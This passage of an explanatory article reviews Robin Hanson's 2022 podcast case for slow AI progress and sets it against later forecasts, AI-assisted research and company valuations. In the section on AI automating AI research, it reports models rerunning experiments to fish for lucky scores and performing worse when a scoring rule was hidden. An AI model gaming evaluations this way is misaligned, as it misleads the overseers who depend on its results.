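# Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of AI (Future of Life Institute Podcast)

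## The 2022 episode and the argument from earlier AI booms

The Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* is a 52-minute podcast interview about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is progressing and when people should start to worry about its safety. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, published it on 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The host, Gus Docker, interviews Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia who worked as an AI researcher in the 1980s and early 1990s.

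Docker suggests that within 30, 50 or 100 years, AI might become both very powerful and general, and its goals might not match human ones. AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Docker asks which measurements would show that such systems were getting closer, and whether the evidence so far justifies research on safety now.

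Hanson doubts that they are close. He had already spent more than a decade arguing against the idea of a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from modest to overwhelming AI ability, far quicker than past technical progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that studies AI forecasting, he described the version he had in mind as a very fast change that happens in one place and that nobody can do much about once it starts. He thought this was possible but less likely than other people believed, mainly because innovation tends to come in many small steps and only now and then in a big one. He also said that people had been swept up in excitement about AI several times before, the same point with which he opened his case in 2022.

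### From AI researcher to skeptic

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hanson recalls that as a graduate student at the University of Chicago in 1982 or 1983, he was browsing journals in the physics library when he came across articles by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. They described AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko, which could also revise the rules of thumb that guided its search. The press was full of predictions that AI was about to transform the economy and people's jobs, and Hanson, by his own account young and naive, roughly believed them. He was also taken with Ted Nelson's writing on hypertext, a precursor of the World Wide Web. In 1984 he left for Silicon Valley with two master's degrees to work on both AI and hypertext.

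He then spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to his university biography, and later took a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology. Much of his work since 1988 has concerned prediction markets, in which people bet on uncertain events and the prices serve as forecasts. So he came to the interview having both joined an AI boom that disappointed and spent much of his career studying how to improve people's forecasts. In a later essay, *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here is the economists' abbreviation for a general-purpose technology), he describes his younger self as "gullibly swallowing the hype".

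### The inside view and the outside view

The argument from past booms depends on psychologists' distinction between the inside view, forecasting a case by reasoning about its particular details and plan, and the outside view, forecasting it from the record of similar past cases. The famous paper about curriculum design that Hanson mentions is *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Its thesis is that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past.

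In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would still take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had nevertheless just written down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. The team continued and finished eight years later, but nobody ever used the book.

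Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke, and he treats the record as a baseline to adjust once one knows more about the case. He also says the method depends on a properly chosen reference class, the set of past cases that one counts as similar. Fox's class was a good one because the cases were of the same kind (teams writing a curriculum from scratch) and he had matched them by stage.

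### Waves of excitement, and a one-in-five chance

Hanson uses past bursts of excitement about machines replacing human work as his reference class. He told Docker that these bursts come roughly every 30 years, and named the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1980s to 1990s and the 2010s, as well as an early one in the 1820s, when people feared that the machines of the Industrial Revolution would take all the jobs. In the modern bursts, money flows into firms, students move into the field, and the press runs gushing articles about progress alongside worried ones about what could go wrong. In November 2022, he thought the latest burst was near its end, or at least past its peak. Docker inferred that a bust might follow, and Hanson added that plenty of work had gone on even at the low points.

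Docker then asked whether Hanson was a contrarian among contrarians, since many people in his circle expected rapid progress. Hanson answered by comparing the situation to a debate over whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. People who believe they were have made the subject the center of their lives, so they have the numbers and the quotations, while the skeptic has other things to do and can only say that it doesn't sound right. An outsider who scores the debate on command of detail will side with the believers. Hanson sees the same pattern wherever a few passionate advocates face a large, indifferent public, and he thinks an outsider learns little from a single debate of this sort but more when the debate repeats. If advocates have forecast the same thing five times and it has failed to happen each time, he says, the chance this time is perhaps no more than one in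 five, though that could still be big enough to deserve attention.

Docker objected that earlier enthusiasts may have had worse data or thought less clearly. Hanson replied that every group of contrarians says this. Each group knows that contrarians are usually wrong, he said, and explains why it is the exception. He does think some contrarian claims have better support than others, and rates the best evidence for UFOs above the best evidence for ghosts and fairies. His prior that UFOs are alien craft is about one in a thousand, and he gives the fast view of AI progress a higher probability, though he isn't sure how much higher. This leaves a very wide range, since one in five is 200 times one in a thousand, so it gives readers little help in deciding how worried to be.

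Hanson had made a more specific case against the boom in a 2016 essay, *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, which used pipes as an analogy. An innovation that made every kind of pipe cheaper could be worth about as much as the world spends on pipes. One that improved only the very largest pipes would make for dramatic demonstrations and good press, but its total value would be modest because most of the value of pipes lies in small ones. Hanson thought deep learning, the technique behind the boom, resembled the second kind of innovation. It needed a great deal of data and scarce experts, whereas most firms would have done better with simple linear regression on cleaned-up data. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated in 2013 that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computers, perhaps within two decades. Hanson argued that if deep learning were the start of that change, firms should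 be succeeding with it at an astonishing rate, but he was hearing that most attempts produced less value than the old methods. He concluded that the boom "must soon bust" insofar as it rested on such hopes.

The AI boom did not bust soon. Ten years later, Krugman (2026), in *After the Bubble Bursts*, still treated the question of an AI bubble as unsettled. The pipes analogy was sound economics, but its premise soon stopped being true. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, asked whether the wave would bust or whether more general systems needing less data and supervision would replace it. The second is close to what happened. A firm can use a large language model without collecting any data of its own, which opens up the small uses where Hanson thought most of the value lay.

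### How much five failures can tell

The one-in-five figure can be checked against Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose every wave has the same unknown chance of success, and every value between 0 and 1 is initially equally plausible. After *n* waves with *s* successes, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five failures give 1/7, or about 14%, which is consistent with Hanson's "no more than" one in five. The result depends on the starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to chances near 0 and near 1, and the result is then 1/12.

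The estimate also depends on how many earlier booms are counted, and Hanson's count varies. In 2019 he listed booms in the 1930s, the 1960s to 1970s and the 1990s to AI Impacts. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* he ties enthusiasm for automation to the stock market and finds four cycles since 1900, with the stock booms ending around 1929, 1973, 2000 "and soon". Either list has three completed failures, for which Laplace's rule gives exactly one in five. Counting only the waves since the invention of the electronic computer leaves two, which gives one in four. The booms also don't fit a regular 30-year cycle. The four gaps between the 1910s and the 2010s average 25 years, while 90 years separate the 1820s from the 1910s. A boom that ended in 1929 is also hard to reconcile with one in the 1930s. The estimate still stays between about one in twelve and one in four, but the cycle is too irregular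 to predict when the next bust will come.

A bigger difficulty is the assumption that every wave has the same chance of success. Fox compared teams at the same stage, but Hanson's waves were at very different stages. Enthusiasts in the 1930s had no computers, and those in the 1980s had machines far weaker than a modern phone. If AGI requires some level of hardware and technique, and both improve over time, then early waves were bound to fail, and their failure is weak evidence about a later one. If people start hoping early enough, any eventual success will also follow a run of failures. People tried and failed to build flying machines for centuries before 1903, and a skeptic relying on that record would have predicted failure in 1903 too.

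The record does undermine one kind of evidence, the impressive demonstration. In *On Economic Singularity*, a review of a book by the AI writer Calum Chace, Hanson complains that such demonstrations were the main reason people gave in every previous automation boom for believing that this time was different. If demonstrations impressed people equally before each failure, being impressed now should not change anyone's view much. He asked AI Impacts whether there is evidence that the present is different, as opposed to evidence that there will be a big difference someday. To methodical readers, this seems the most useful form of the argument because it leaves room for an answer. Hanson granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, stood out from a smooth trend, but he thought computer science had produced jumps of that size for 70 years.

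The base rate for contrarians is weaker. Hanson tells listeners to look at the overall data set but cites no data, and it is not obvious who the contrarians were. In the 2019 interview, he accepted that many people, when asked how long human-level AI will take, say 40 or 50 years. He had reasons to distrust those answers, but his own estimate of at least a century, and perhaps several, was unusual by comparison.

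### Who picks the reference class

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once shared a blog with Hanson, had attacked this style of argument in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepts the outside view for homework. If a student has planned three times to finish about ten days early and each time finished only a day or two before the deadline, he would predict the same again and ignore the student's reasons for expecting a different result. The new assignment is like another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. Yudkowsky argues that self-improving AI does not come from any barrel that people have sampled.

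Yudkowsky calls the resulting contest "reference class tennis". A commenter had classed the subject with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky could class it with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that people who expect continuity will look absurdly cautious. In 2008, Hanson had used a third class: the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth. From those he extrapolated a coming economy that doubles every week or two. That example is awkward for his argument in the podcast, because he took the outside view both times but forecast an upheaval from one class and a likely false alarm from the other. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, since the upheaval could come long after the present boom, but they plainly depend heavily on the choice of class.

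Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and was not trying to end the conversation. He regards inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum and cares about how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are. Outside views use surface features that people already know to be informative, while inside views use internal concepts and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky answered that one should list the events without their labels and ask how much they imply about the current case. He thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI looked weak by that test.

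Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, criticized how people use the term "outside view" in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He lists the meanings it had acquired, including extrapolating trends, deferring to crowds or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting whatever sounds weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved an actual reference class, and he objected that the rest benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He reserves "analogy" for comparisons with few cases and looser similarities. By those definitions, Hanson's five waves are an analogy, his remark about contrarians is a reference class without the data, and his figure for UFOs is a prior. One commenter defended the old terms as a fair way to distinguish looking at patterns from looking at mechanisms, as long as nobody assumes that looking at patterns is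 automatically better.

Hanson's argument is stronger than the label "conversation-halter" suggests. The waves he cites are public events that anyone can look up without first accepting a theory of intelligence, so he has less room to pick concepts that suit his conclusion. Later in the interview, he also names signs that would move him away from the base rate, which is the kind of adjustment Kahneman recommends.

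### Forecasts since 2025

Recent forecasts offer one way to check whether enthusiasts still expect progress too soon. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that most groups had underestimated it. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted for six months ahead tended to take between six and 18 months.

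Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has a stake in the result, but he also reports his own misses. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

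Some forecasters came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts for that year with the results and found that most medians were close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. In both studies, the larger errors were underestimates of progress, the opposite of what one would expect from Hanson's picture of overexcited advocates.

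Eighteen months in the middle of a boom, however, is a poor sample for judging how booms end. A similar exercise covering the 18 months to the start of 1999 would have made the internet's enthusiasts look good. Most of Todd's questions also concern what AI can do, while Hanson judges each boom by its effect on jobs. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he says the promise in each boom was that machines would put everyone out of a job, and the outcome was slow and steady displacement. Todd's results fit Hanson's view better on that measure. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and Todd finds none.

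## Extrapolating past progress, and what could break the trend

Past booms are a reason to doubt enthusiasts, but they don't show when AGI will arrive. To estimate that, Hanson extrapolates from the history of computing. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he starts in the 1950s, when computers first came into substantial use, and describes 70 years of fairly steady hardware gains. He says that if hardware improves by a factor of two every two years on average, the factor is sometimes three and sometimes 1.5, but these variations are small compared with the trend.

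Algorithms for standard jobs such as inverting a matrix have improved about as fast as hardware, which is surprising because software needed no new industry on the scale of chipmaking. Hanson argues that better hardware causes better software. Every algorithm needs a fixed amount of computation plus an amount that grows with the size of the problem. Some good algorithms have a fixed part so large that nobody can try them on a slow machine, and cheaper computing lets people try more of them.

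Most of the advances also helped with only one kind of application, though a few, like faster sorting, helped almost everywhere. Lumpiness is the extent to which progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. Hanson thinks computing has been only mildly lumpy, much like railroads and nuclear reactors.

### From a rate to a date

Hanson projects progress toward a half-income milestone, the point at which as much of the world's income goes to computers and software as to human workers. Most income today goes to people, chiefly for mental work, and the share that goes to computing is small and growing slowly. He chose this milestone partly because by then people should have insurance against losing their wages. The projection assumes only more of the specialized systems that already exist, so the world could reach the milestone without AGI.

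To estimate the date, he uses what can be called the fractional-progress method:

years left = 20 × (distance left ÷ distance covered in the last 20 years)

A ratio of five gives an answer of a century. Docker took this as a forecast, but Hanson had picked five only to show how the method works. His own past estimates were several centuries.

Those attempts go back to Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post that he updated until 2017. After attending a conference on probability in AI, two decades after his own time in the field, he guessed that the area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. He then put the question to about 15 experts, mostly at conferences and workshops, asking them to judge each field as people had understood it 20 years earlier, since a field redefined around its successes will always seem to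 have done well. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation and Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing. A specialist in robotic grasping said less than 1%. Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction, a type of puzzle-solving, had passed human level before the 20 years began.

If a field has covered 5% of the distance to human level in 20 years, the distance left is 19 times the distance covered and would take 380 years at the same pace. At 10%, the ratio is nine and the wait is 180 years. A ratio of five would mean that a field had covered about 17% of the distance, which is more than most of Hanson's experts reported.

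AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares these answers with a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Those researchers reported how long they had worked in a subfield and estimated what fraction of the distance to human level the subfield had covered in that time. AI Impacts extrapolated each answer in a straight line and took the median.

| Respondents | Number | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
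|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in subfield | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

The figure of 372 years comes from a single answer of 5% given in 2012 (400 years in total, minus the 20 already gone and the eight from 2012 to 2020). Hanson suggested that his number was higher because he had asked only veterans, and the table partly supports him. But it is not obvious that veterans judge progress better. If progress had recently sped up, they would be averaging in many slow years, and 67% of the 2016 respondents reported acceleration, compared with four of the nine people in Hanson's sample who answered that question. AI Impacts also allows that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, and eight people are too few to settle the question.

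Later events favor the newcomers, at least on language. Cardie's 20%, the most optimistic figure above for a field still short of human level, implies human-level language processing in 2093. GDPval tests AI on well-specified tasks from 44 occupations. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), a review for 80,000 Hours, reports that by July 2026, AI graders preferred a human professional's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time on these tasks. Human graders might have favored the model less often, but 2093 is now hard to defend.

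### The compounding objection

Mark Xu, writing up interviews with Carl Shulman, argued that the method itself was at fault. Suppose you invest $1 at 10% a year and want $10 billion, which takes about 241 years. After 217 years you have $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, so a straight-line forecast would put the total at 2,174 years, about nine times too long. The last 90% of the money arrives in the next 24 years. The straight-line forecast works only if you measure progress by the logarithm of wealth. On that scale, you are a tenth of the way there after 24 years, when you have $10, and ten times 24 is close to the actual total.

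The inputs to AI research compounded in the same way. The computation available to researchers grew about a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson's survey, so extrapolating at "current rates of progress" means assuming that such growth continues. Xu and Shulman extended this growth by 372 years. If world output grew 3.5% a year, spending on the largest training run would grow by a factor of about 10⁵. If the price of computation fell tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar would buy about 10⁴⁸ times more computation. Together, these would give the largest run 10⁵³ times more computation. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so the largest run in the 2390s would use about 10⁷⁶ operations.

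That is beyond known physical limits and far more than evolution needed to produce human brains. Even the veterans' 142 years imply 10⁴³ operations, which Xu and Shulman thought comparable to evolution's total, although evolution, unlike AI research, had no engineers guiding it. They concluded that experts' sense of progress must speed up near the end. Similarly, few people would rate a chimpanzee-level AI at 90% of the way to human level, yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans.

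Hanson did not respond to a draft, but his other writing suggests a reply. He counts economic doublings instead of calendar years. If the economy doubles every 15 years, it doubles 20 times in three centuries, and he seems to accept that human-level AI needs that much growth in inputs. He could add that ideas are scarcer than computation, so researchers with unlimited hardware still wouldn't know what to build.

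Counting doublings doesn't remove the absurd total, however, and the appeal to scarce ideas conflicts with Hanson's own view that cheap hardware is what lets people find new algorithms. Xu and Shulman's argument doesn't establish a short timeline either. They noted that the 36-year estimate has a milder version of the same problem, because spending on the largest models could not keep growing as fast as it had. But they do show that "5% in 20 years" is too weak a basis for predicting a timeline of centuries.

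### Collapse and emulated brains

Hanson's projection assumes that nothing disrupts the trend, and he told Docker about three things that could. One is a collapse of civilization, which would stop progress, though he notes that the trends have already continued through some highly disruptive events.

The next possibility is whole-brain emulation, the subject of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016). An emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, model how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the whole model on a fast enough computer. They wouldn't need to understand how the brain produces thought, just as one can copy a program to a new machine without understanding its code.

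Growth would speed up because factories could make workers. Today, an economy can build machines quickly but needs about 20 years to raise and train a person, and each extra machine is worth less without more people to use it. Copying a trained em onto new hardware could take moments. The economy would then use its output to build more computers, which would run more ems, who would produce more output. Hanson estimates that this economy would double every month or faster, instead of every 15 years. He also expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a human, so a month would feel like 80 years to it.

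Ems would take over the work of improving ordinary AI. If they arrived with ten economic doublings still to go, the remaining work would take ten months instead of 150 years. Hanson's long forecast is therefore an estimate of how much work remains, and that work would take centuries only if people did it without ems.

### Lumpiness and the fast-takeoff debate

The third departure is an innovation much bigger or more general than any so far in computing. Hanson said he had heard about this one most over the decades, and he had debated it with Yudkowsky in 2008.

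Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains, which stay the same from year to year, have produced all the progress in computing. Once an AI does the research, each improvement also makes the researcher better. He thought this loop would probably fizzle out or explode, because a steady pace would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. Human brains are also similar in design to chimpanzee brains, yet humans built cities and rockets, so modest changes in design can apparently have huge effects. An AI that found a few such changes, and could copy itself onto more hardware, might go from unimpressive to dominant within weeks or even hours.

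Hanson replied that a mind is mostly a large collection of specific tools and knowledge, which takes a long time to accumulate. A project that pulled far ahead would have to out-innovate the rest of the world, including rivals who buy, copy and adapt its ideas. In the 2019 AI Impacts interview, he supported this with evidence on how lumpy innovation is. Citations are distributed among academic papers in much the same way in every field, and the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of the total. The best available locomotive has improved in some jumps since about 1800, but they account for little of the overall gain. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work. On the difference between humans and chimpanzees, he reads the research as showing that language and culture came from several modest brain improvements. He said that evidence of an important difference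 in architecture would change his mind.

Lumpiness matters so much to Hanson because it determines the chance of an early surprise. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it happening in the next five years is about 2.5%. If it needs four such breakthroughs in sequence, each taking 50 years on average, the chance falls to about four in a million. That low chance depends entirely on the 200-year estimate, so even with smooth progress, human-level AI could arrive early if less progress is needed or it comes faster than expected.

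The record since 2022 seems to fit Hanson's expectation that progress comes in small lumps. Wiblin reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its Mythos model made roughly six months' worth of progress in three months, after which the earlier pace resumed. Wiblin attributes the jump to the model's unusual size. A three-month lead is a small lump by Hanson's standards. He was less right about how general AI systems would be, since one kind of model now writes code, proves theorems and drafts contracts.

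### AI that improves AI

The current form of Yudkowsky's argument is about AI doing all the research that produces better AI, with no human intervention, which the UK government's AI Security Institute calls recursive self-improvement in its *Technical primer* (November 2026). In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. Roughly, if doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles the quality of the software, AI researchers can speed themselves up indefinitely on fixed hardware. If quality less than doubles, this feedback weakens. They also consider whether a shortage of computing power, or the time needed to train each new system, would slow the process.

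There is now some evidence that the loop has started. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

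Doubling the pace of AI progress would take a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that capability depends on training computation as well as on methods, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If researchers' labor and computation for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, labor must have become four to nine times as productive, because the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of labor productivity. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the boost today is tenfold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, stresses that this number is very uncertain.

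Tests of research skill give a more mixed picture. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026), a model designs experiments on eight AI research problems and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed AI agent writes and runs the code. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, and the researchers kept the best human attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 matched these attempts in less than half the computing time (2.3 times as efficient, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The trend therefore depends on what one measures, as it does with Xu and Shulman's investor. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring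 rule on four problems, efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component that did not already exist in the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, which makes the finding weaker evidence of a serious limit on the models. Hanson's view of innovation makes it even less reassuring, because if most progress comes from many small improvements, AI that only combines and modifies known methods could supply a great deal of it.

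Epoch AI tested directly whether AI models can invent training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each to devise a method as good as one that humans had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's method, apparently adapted from earlier work, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it fully. The test covered only one method, so it is weak evidence of how often AI would fail elsewhere. However, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two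 case studies, in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions but the original authors rejected their results.

So far, AI speeds up the parts of research where a computer can check the result, while people still choose the problems and judge the answers. This is the kind of feedback Yudkowsky described, and Hanson's straight-line extrapolation leaves it out. It has not yet put one project far ahead of the rest of the world, the part of the scenario Hanson doubted most.

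### Timelines in 2026

Most forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than Hanson did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. If we include the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree by 2100, the experts' forecast reaches a 50% chance of AGI in roughly the late 2050s.

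Wiblin expects AI research to be automated much earlier. In July 2026, he thought full automation was plausible by 2028, and said the year's evidence had shortened his timeline to AGI by about one year. He also gave reasons why it might take until the mid-2030s or longer. Nobody knows which skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help, or whether training on checkable tasks such as coding carries over to messy ones. Current models may lack some crucial abilities, such as original insight. A company that replaced all its researchers with AI might still have to wait for computer chips.

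Hanson's skepticism has held up best on messy tasks. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that when experienced researchers see an impressive result, they can list the simplifying assumptions that made the problem easier. Wiblin describes an AI manager that ran a real café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

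## Economic signals: share prices, jobs and customer revenue

Hanson argues that if investors saw signs that the trend in computing was about to break, they would bid up whatever stood to profit, including the computers best suited to the new technology, the software companies likely to own it, and the wages of people who know how to use it. Cities and countries that hosted those companies would expect more tax revenue. He also suggests checking whether employers have begun to automate different kinds of jobs and whether customers are paying for the latest AI products.

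### Share prices

Docker pointed out that much of this already seemed to be happening in 2022. Investors were putting a lot of money into AI, machine-learning researchers earned very high salaries, and Google had a very high valuation. Hanson replied that a share price can rise substantially if investors see even a small chance of a huge payoff, such as a 5% chance that Google becomes the pivotal company within 20 years. He preferred to compare the boom with earlier ones. He said that technology companies gained more value relative to other sectors in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s than in the decade before the interview, but he gave no figures for either period.

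Hanson also asked where the price changes should appear, and described the economy as a set of nested circles. Technology, perhaps a quarter of the economy, contains computing, which contains AI, then machine learning, then deep learning. Deep learning was a tiny part of the world economy in 2022, so it could boom without affecting the rest. If investors expected AI to change the whole economy, they should have been moving prices in the outer circles too. Hanson thought AI had had little effect on valuations across the computer industry, and he found it implausible that AI was the main driver of Google's or Apple's share price.

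Docker objected that markets have sometimes missed big changes or bet on the wrong ones. Hanson moved on to his next measure without answering. Later events support Docker's objection, because if share prices in November 2022 showed as little sign of a boom as Hanson said, investors failed to foresee one that was about to start.

The inner circles have since grown much larger. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $852 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. By October, OpenAI was negotiating a funding round that would value it at about $1.43 trillion, and several investors expected Anthropic to go public at $2 trillion or more. Sales of AI chips have grown too. Nvidia's reported data-center revenue rose from about $15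 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to about $115 billion two years later.

Such prices could mean that a transformation is coming or that investors are being irrational. Peterson's method helps interpret them by working backward from a company's valuation. He assumes that the company's sales grow at a constant rate for ten years and calculates how large they must become for the future cash to be worth that much today. The answer depends heavily on the discount rate, which is the annual return investors demand, and on the cash margin, which is the share of revenue left after all costs and investment.

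| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation used | $852 billion | $965 billion |
| Annual sales pace at the time | about $24 billion | over $47 billion |
| Sales needed in year ten (10% discount rate, 40% margin) | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| Sales needed in year ten (15% discount rate, 25% margin) | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |

Under the harsher assumptions, sales would have to grow every year for a decade, by 49% a year at OpenAI and 41% at Anthropic. About three quarters of the value would still come from cash earned after year ten. Peterson also tried the higher October values of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic. At those values, the two companies together would need between $1.4 trillion and $5.4 trillion a year.

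Those are large sums for two companies, but even the largest is less than 5% of what the world produces today. So an investor can think the prices are fair without expecting anything like Hanson's half-income milestone, when computers earn as much as workers. The prices could also understate a transformation that does come, because they reflect expected profits for shareholders, which can differ greatly from the effect on everyone else. Peterson points out that AI developers may capture little of the value they create if other firms control the factories and distribution networks needed to bring products to market.

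Valuations from private funding rounds also warrant some caution. A funding round sets a price for preferred shares, which often carry protections that other shares lack, so applying that price to every share can overstate the company's value. Some investors also sell computing services to the companies they fund, so they can profit from those sales even if the shares do poorly.

To study the outermost circle, the whole economy, economists have looked at interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so either belief should raise long-term interest rates after inflation. Because those rates were low, the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative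 AI?* (2025), examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell, but one would expect them to rise if each release had made explosive growth or catastrophe seem more likely. This fits Hanson's view that investors did not expect an economy-wide break, though Docker's objection applies to bond investors too.

The bust that Hanson expected has not shown up in company revenue either. In May 2025, two Effective Altruism Forum users, Remmelt and Marcus, bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, at odds implying about a 17% chance of a crash. A crash required two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data center revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Both AI companies are far above their thresholds, so Remmelt, who bet on a crash, has effectively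 lost. The thresholds were very low, though, and share prices could fall a long way without revenue dropping below them.

### Which jobs employers automate

Hanson's second measure was a study he did with Keller Scholl, then a graduate student at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, to find out whether a new kind of automation had begun to spread through the US economy. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. The reports came from O*NET, a US government database that also describes each occupation's tasks and working conditions. *Economics Letters* published a shorter version of the paper in 2020.

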